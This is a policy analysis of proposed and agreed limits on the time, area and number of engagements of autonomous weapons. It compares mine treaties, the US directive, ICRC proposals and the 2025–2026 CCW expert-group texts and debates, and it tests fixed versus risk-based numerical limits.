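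The Protocol also lets a mine stay active longer if armed forces do more to control the area around it. Anti-personnel mines laid by hand must meet the same standards unless they lie in a marked area that soldiers monitor, with a fence or other barrier to keep civilians out. Inside such an area, the Protocol sets no limit on the number of days a mine may stay active. For mines that throw fragments in one direction, soldiers can do without the fence for up to 72 hours if they stay close by and keep civilians out.

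The Protocol sets no such figures for anti-vehicle mines scattered from a distance. They must have a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism "to the extent feasible", and a backup that stops them from working once they no longer serve their military purpose. A commander who wants to keep a road closed could argue that the mines still serve that purpose long after they were laid.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) is also a precedent for limiting the number of engagements. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions from its ban if they meet other conditions. Each submunition must be able to detect and engage a single target object, and must have electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. One such weapon can therefore make at most nine engagements, though an army may fire many at once.

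### Mines stay where people put them

These treaties show that states can agree on numerical limits for weapons that act without human intervention, including how often the mechanism that stops them may fail. States did so without first agreeing on exactly how long an "attack" lasts. The treaties also let time, area and supervision partly substitute for each other, and a sensible limit on width would have to do the same.

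The numbers are much harder to apply to weapons that move. A drifting mine in a two-knot current travels 3.7 km in an hour. A munition flying at 185 km/h covers 50 times that distance and could pass several towns. A one-hour limit without a perimeter is therefore far looser for the munition than for the mine. The torpedo rule fits better, because it requires a moving weapon to become harmless as soon as it has missed. But torpedoes in 1907 did not search for targets, so the drafters did not have to decide how long a search could last.

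The 30-day and 120-day standards are mainly meant to stop mines from killing people after the fighting has moved elsewhere. A loitering munition runs out of fuel within hours, so it could meet a 30-day limit and still spend the whole morning over the market. The permitted failure rates also measure only whether a mine stops working on time. None of these treaties limits how often a weapon may mistake a civilian object for a target, which matters more for a weapon that flies around comparing what it finds with a target profile.

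The history of anti-personnel mines suggests that time limits may not be enough. A year after states adopted standards for these mines, a large majority decided that the standards did not protect civilians sufficiently and agreed to ban the mines altogether. Anti-vehicle mines remained lawful. The ICRC draws on this history to argue for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and limiting those that target objects. After the ban, the number of mine victims fell greatly, but some military powers refused to give up the mines before their potential adversaries did.

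## Limits on time and area that states have proposed and agreed

States have set numerical limits for mines but have agreed only on general wording for weapons that search for their targets. The main texts come from the US Department of Defense, the ICRC and the Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They differ in which limits they list and in whether armed forces must apply them.

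### Keeping to what the commander intended

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The 2012 version required a weapon to complete its engagements within a time consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. The revision added limits on geographic area and other operational constraints. A weapon that cannot keep to these limits must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues.

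The directive sets no maximum time or area. A munition that a commander sends to search 3,600 km² for nine hours complies if it does exactly that. The rule still has some value, because a weapon can keep to an intended time and area only if someone has chosen them. The rule fails when the weapon's settings don't match the commander's intention. If a commander wants a search to end after six hours but the crew leaves the timer at nine, the munition will search for three hours too long unless someone can recall it.

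The directive also bars weapons it calls semi-autonomous, which attack only targets an operator has selected, from choosing other targets when they lose their radio link. In Scharre's terms, they must be fail-safe. This would rule out a drone that starts choosing its own targets when jammed, but not one that the department has approved as an autonomous weapon from the start. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

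The directive binds only US forces, and the department that wrote it can rewrite it.

### What the ICRC wants to limit

In 2021 the ICRC proposed that states ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people. For all others it proposed limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, for example to those where no civilians are present. People would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and deactivate it in time. The ICRC has since repeated these recommendations in its position paper on autonomous weapons and the law of war.

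Like the American directive, the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives no figures in hours or square kilometres, but it is stricter because a weapon must meet all of its limits at once. A nine-hour search over a town could match a commander's intentions, as the directive requires, and still fail the ICRC's limit on situations of use because civilians are present.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because other objects can stop being military objectives before the weapon strikes. A civilian bus carrying soldiers, for example, is a military objective only while they use it. The restriction would partly serve the same purpose as a time limit, since the commander's assessment of the object would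 stay valid for longer, but it would not protect people who gather around a tank after launch.

### The draft of December 2025

The parties to the CCW agreed in 2013 to start discussing these weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The group then spent three years drafting elements of a possible treaty or other instrument. The group decides by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block a text.

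The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, was the most detailed draft on the width of the decision cycle. Its measures included four that bear on it directly. States should:

- limit the scale of the operation, including the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously
- make sure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example through machine learning during the mission
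- make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or build in a mechanism that destroys or disables it, or both
- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The other measures depend on the one on mission parameters. A perimeter set by a commander does not confine the weapon if its software can extend that perimeter when it finds no targets.

The measure on deactivation is weaker than it looks because it allows a self-destruct mechanism in place of a stop order. A munition with no radio link would comply if it destroyed itself when its fuel ran low, even though nobody could call it back before then.

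The draft prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires, but only recommended the measures above, which states "should" take. The whole text was provisional until states had agreed on every part of it.

### What governments argued about in the last week

The perimeter rule seems to have been removed by July 2026. In its paper on that month's draft, the ICRC refers to four control measures, where December's draft had five, and criticises the removal of the restriction on targets. Losing the perimeter may not matter much if a limit on geographical scope remains, though "scope" is vaguer than a boundary on a map, which shows a crew where the weapon must stop.

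The group held its final session from 31 August to 4 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript, records a long debate on the control measures. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had proposed a version of the measures that no longer mentioned the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed the deletion. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the phrase back, and the ICRC said that Portugal, Ireland and Egypt did too. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the number of engagements but wanted the text to be concrete. It said that limiting the number of engagements allowed before some kind of reauthorisation was a very practical way to keep results in line with what people had intended.

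Norway's argument is the better one when a weapon can strike repeatedly, because a force could describe the scale of an operation by the number of drones it launches and leave each drone free to fire all its missiles. The phrase adds nothing for a munition with one warhead, which can strike only once.

China objected to far more of the wording. It found the limits on scale, duration and geographical scope "quite limiting" and proposed to keep only the limit on types of targets. It argued that forces can protect civilians by different methods in different battles, and that no list of methods can be complete. That is true, but it is a reason to add methods to the list. A limit on target types alone would let a munition search for radars over any number of towns until its fuel ran out.

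Governments also disagreed about whether the measures were duties. Israel regarded them as practical tools for particular circumstances and wanted to add "where appropriate". It said that the United States and South Korea, among others, read the list the same way. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. Bangladesh feared that words such as "can limit" would make the safeguards optional, and Pakistan did not want states to pick among them at their convenience. The ICRC argued that the measures were already a minimum and that all of them applied to every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary.

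On recall, Ireland proposed that people must keep the ability to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Both are right about missiles and guns, but a munition without a radio link passes that point at launch, possibly nine hours before it strikes. Finland also noted that the weapon's own software can abort an attack at any point. The software can respond only to what the weapon's sensors detect, however, and a radar seeker can't detect a ceasefire.

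Norway tried to reconcile the positions by reading Ireland's wording as not demanding constant control. On this reading, whenever the law requires a new judgement, people must be able to apply it to the weapon. This is close to the duty to cancel an unlawful attack, and would create a need for a radio link or a short search wherever the situation is likely to change.

### A group people have identified and a class the machine searches

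These limits apply to a weapon only if it counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. The group agreed to describe such systems by what they can do, regardless of what their designers intended. Just before the report was adopted, the chair put on record how the group understood one phrase in the description, "specific group of targets". In the United Nations transcript of 4 September, he says it means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people specify only a category and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the system still counts as autonomous.

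A crew can fire British Brimstone missiles at a group of targets that people have determined, such as a column of ten tanks that the crew has found and that ten missiles divide among themselves. The crew can also send the missiles to search an area for anything that matches a tank, in which case people have determined only a class of target. Under a test of capability, the missile would presumably count as autonomous because of this second use. The American directive makes a similar distinction, since its semi-autonomous weapons may attack "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

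This partly settles the ICRC's disagreement with Scharre and Horowitz over whether choosing a group amounts to choosing the targets in it. But it doesn't limit how long the group remains "specific". Suppose a crew identifies the column at dawn and launches munitions that arrive two hours later. By then some of the tanks may have left and other vehicles joined. Software that looks for "the column" has to determine which vehicles belong to it, which is very close to choosing targets from a class. The distinction would be much clearer if the flight took two minutes.

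### The report of September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on 4 September. The chair had proposed stopping the clock that evening, and according to Human Rights Watch the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 states agreed.

It is unclear which of December's limits remain in the final report. The UN's disarmament office lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026), but neither the chair's later summary nor Human Rights Watch's account quotes the report's wording on duration, area or number of engagements.

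The available evidence allows a guess at which limits the report kept. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair told a preparatory meeting that the report requires control and human judgement and specifies "relevant measures", so some list of measures survived. On 3 September, according to another United Nations transcript, he had said that one control measure, probably the one on the scale of operations given its place in the list, was essentially in line with the 2023 report, with a clarification to make it operational. The 2023 report named types of targets, duration, geographical scope and scale, but not the number of engagements, so the first four limits may have survived and the last may not. However, governments went on bargaining for another day and a half, and Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought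 fundamental changes at the last minute.

Human Rights Watch lists other deletions, which it attributes to certain states, including Russia and the United States. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Limits on time and area are less useful without predictability, because a commander who sets a one-hour limit has to know roughly what the weapon will do in that hour. The chair's summary still mentions a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, which may cover predictability in weaker terms.

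| Text | Time | Area | Number of engagements | Stopping the weapon | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive (2023) | As commander and operator intend | As they intend | Not named | Ends the engagement or gets operator input if it cannot keep to the limits | National policy |
| ICRC proposal (2021) | Limited | Limited | Part of the limit on scale | Supervision, intervention and deactivation in time | Proposal for binding rules |
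| Draft of December 2025 | Limited | Limited, with a defined perimeter | Limited | Deactivation in time, self-destruction or both | Provisional, "should" |
| Chair's version, final week | Limited | Limited | Only as part of "scale" | Ability to deactivate | Disputed |
| Report of September 2026 | Probably limited | Probably limited | Probably not named | Not established | Consensus, not binding |

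Turkey said before the adoption that it would read the report's references to control and human judgement as creating no new legal standard and not requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It took "must" to mean only obligations that a state already has. It also held that a weapon may act autonomously, including to protect itself, within parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. On that reading, an uncrewed aircraft could apparently fire at something that threatened it without further approval, if a person had authorised this before take-off.

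Like Turkey, Norway and Pakistan accepted that the law does not require constant control, although they wanted stronger wording. But "not constant" covers both a weapon that a person reviews every ten minutes and one that nobody reviews for nine hours. Governments have agreed that some time may pass between human decisions, but have said almost nothing about how much.

### Two more years

Anews reports that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, gave the group of experts another two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to one was still open.

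The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The article cites a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS that most countries supported a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed it.

Counts of supporters vary with the question. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Midway through the November conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots ran the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC cites 163 states that backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution in October, but the resolution called for negotiating "an instrument", which is a looser demand. None of these majorities was enough under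 the consensus rule.

### For and against binding limits

Supporters of binding rules want states to settle the limits before armed forces get used to operating without them. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the UN human rights office fears that weapons which target people will reach armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them.

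States also have a military reason to make the limits mutual. A force that stops its munitions after an hour gives up targets that they would have found later. If its enemy accepts no such limit, the force is at a disadvantage, and its commanders will want to drop the rule when the war goes badly. A treaty at least lets each side demand the same restraint of the other. Its effect would be limited if the states that use these weapons most stayed out, as some military powers did with the ban on anti-personnel mines.

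Russia argued against new rules at the preparatory meeting in September. It said international law already applies in full to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. It also claimed that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and it wanted each state to decide on the forms and methods of human control. Israel also said existing law is sufficient. The United States has opposed a binding instrument on similar grounds, although it was willing to discuss how people put their judgements into effect. Pakistan recalled an American proposal that would let people do this through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before anyone uses the weapon.

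Russia's claim about harm may be right for some weapons, but it isn't an argument against limits on time and area. A munition that is more accurate than a shell is still more accurate if it has to stop after an hour. The word "preventive" also no longer fits, given reports that Russia has already used drones in Ukraine that choose their own targets. Leaving the method of control to each state is a more serious proposal because conditions differ so much, but states would then have no agreed limit to hold each other to.

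A better objection is that nobody could verify the limits. An inspector can work out how long a munition can fly by measuring its fuel tank or battery, but the time limit is an entry in a mission file that the crew can change before the next launch. This makes breaches hard to prove, though the same is true of much of the law of war, since outsiders also can't see what a pilot knew before dropping a bomb.

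### Why none of the texts has a number

The ICRC told the group that the measures set no maximum area or time. It supports this because the details have to vary with the weapon and the place. Numerical limits also face a political obstacle, because if China finds even the word "duration" too limiting, it is unlikely to accept a figure.

Because an enemy could exploit a published time limit, armed forces may also have a reason to oppose one even if they usually kept to it in practice. A radar crew that knew every enemy munition had to stop searching after 60 minutes could switch off its radar until that time had passed. A maximum can also become a standard setting. Commanders who now stop after 20 minutes because they are unsure of the area might start to treat 60 minutes as approved.

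### Testing a fixed limit

If states agreed that no weapon may act for more than one hour, or over more than 100 km², without a new human decision, the rule would be easy to teach. A crew that programmed a weapon to act for nine hours would clearly have broken it.

The rule would also prohibit many of the safer uses. A munition could not spend nine hours searching an empty desert for military radars. Some air-defence missiles cover a circle of 196,000 km², almost 2,000 times the area limit. A ship's crew would have to renew the authorisation every hour to leave its gun in automatic mode for a four-hour watch, and a sailor who does that every day for months will probably start doing it without thinking.

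The rule would still allow some of the worst uses. A circle of 100 km² has a radius of 5.6 km, so a munition could search an entire town for 59 minutes at midday. Assuming a speed of 100 km/h, the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia could fly for at most 48 minutes, so it would have met the time limit.

With the invented figures for the seabed and the market, the expected number of wrong matches in an hour is 36 in the market and about 0.000001 on the seabed. A one-hour limit therefore permits over 30 million times as much risk in the market as on the seabed.

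States could instead set a maximum risk and let each commander calculate how long the weapon may act. If they allowed 0.001 expected wrong matches for each human decision, the weapon on the seabed could act for about 36 days, and the munition that meets 33 lookalikes in nine hours over open sea could search for just over a minute and a half. In the market the limit would be a tenth of a second, which amounts to a ban. These limits look much more sensible than a flat one-hour limit.

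The calculation depends on the false-match rate, which commanders don't know well and manufacturers have an incentive to understate. If a manufacturer claimed one error in 100,000 instead of one in 100, the limit on the seabed would grow from 36 days to 100 years. A flat limit is crude, but it doesn't depend on the claimed error rate.

The December draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate" control. This standard can suit any place, but like the legal test of reasonableness, it sets few limits that a crew could clearly violate.

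A single numerical limit for all weapons would work worse than a judgement about context, but numerical limits could still be useful within categories. States could set a short maximum time for weapons that search where civilians live, a longer one for open sea and desert, and no maximum for supervised guns that fire only at incoming missiles. The rules on mines already work roughly like this, with stricter time limits where nobody fences and monitors the area. Governments would argue about where a populated area begins, but that question is narrower than what "context-appropriate" means.

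States could also require commanders to set their own limits, without prescribing the numbers. Before each launch, the commander would have to record the maximum time, the perimeter, the maximum number of engagements and the reasons for them. The American directive comes close to requiring this, because a weapon can hardly stay within an intended time and area unless someone has specified them. A careless commander could still set a limit of nine hours, but would have to sign the record and explain why conditions in the area would not change in that time.
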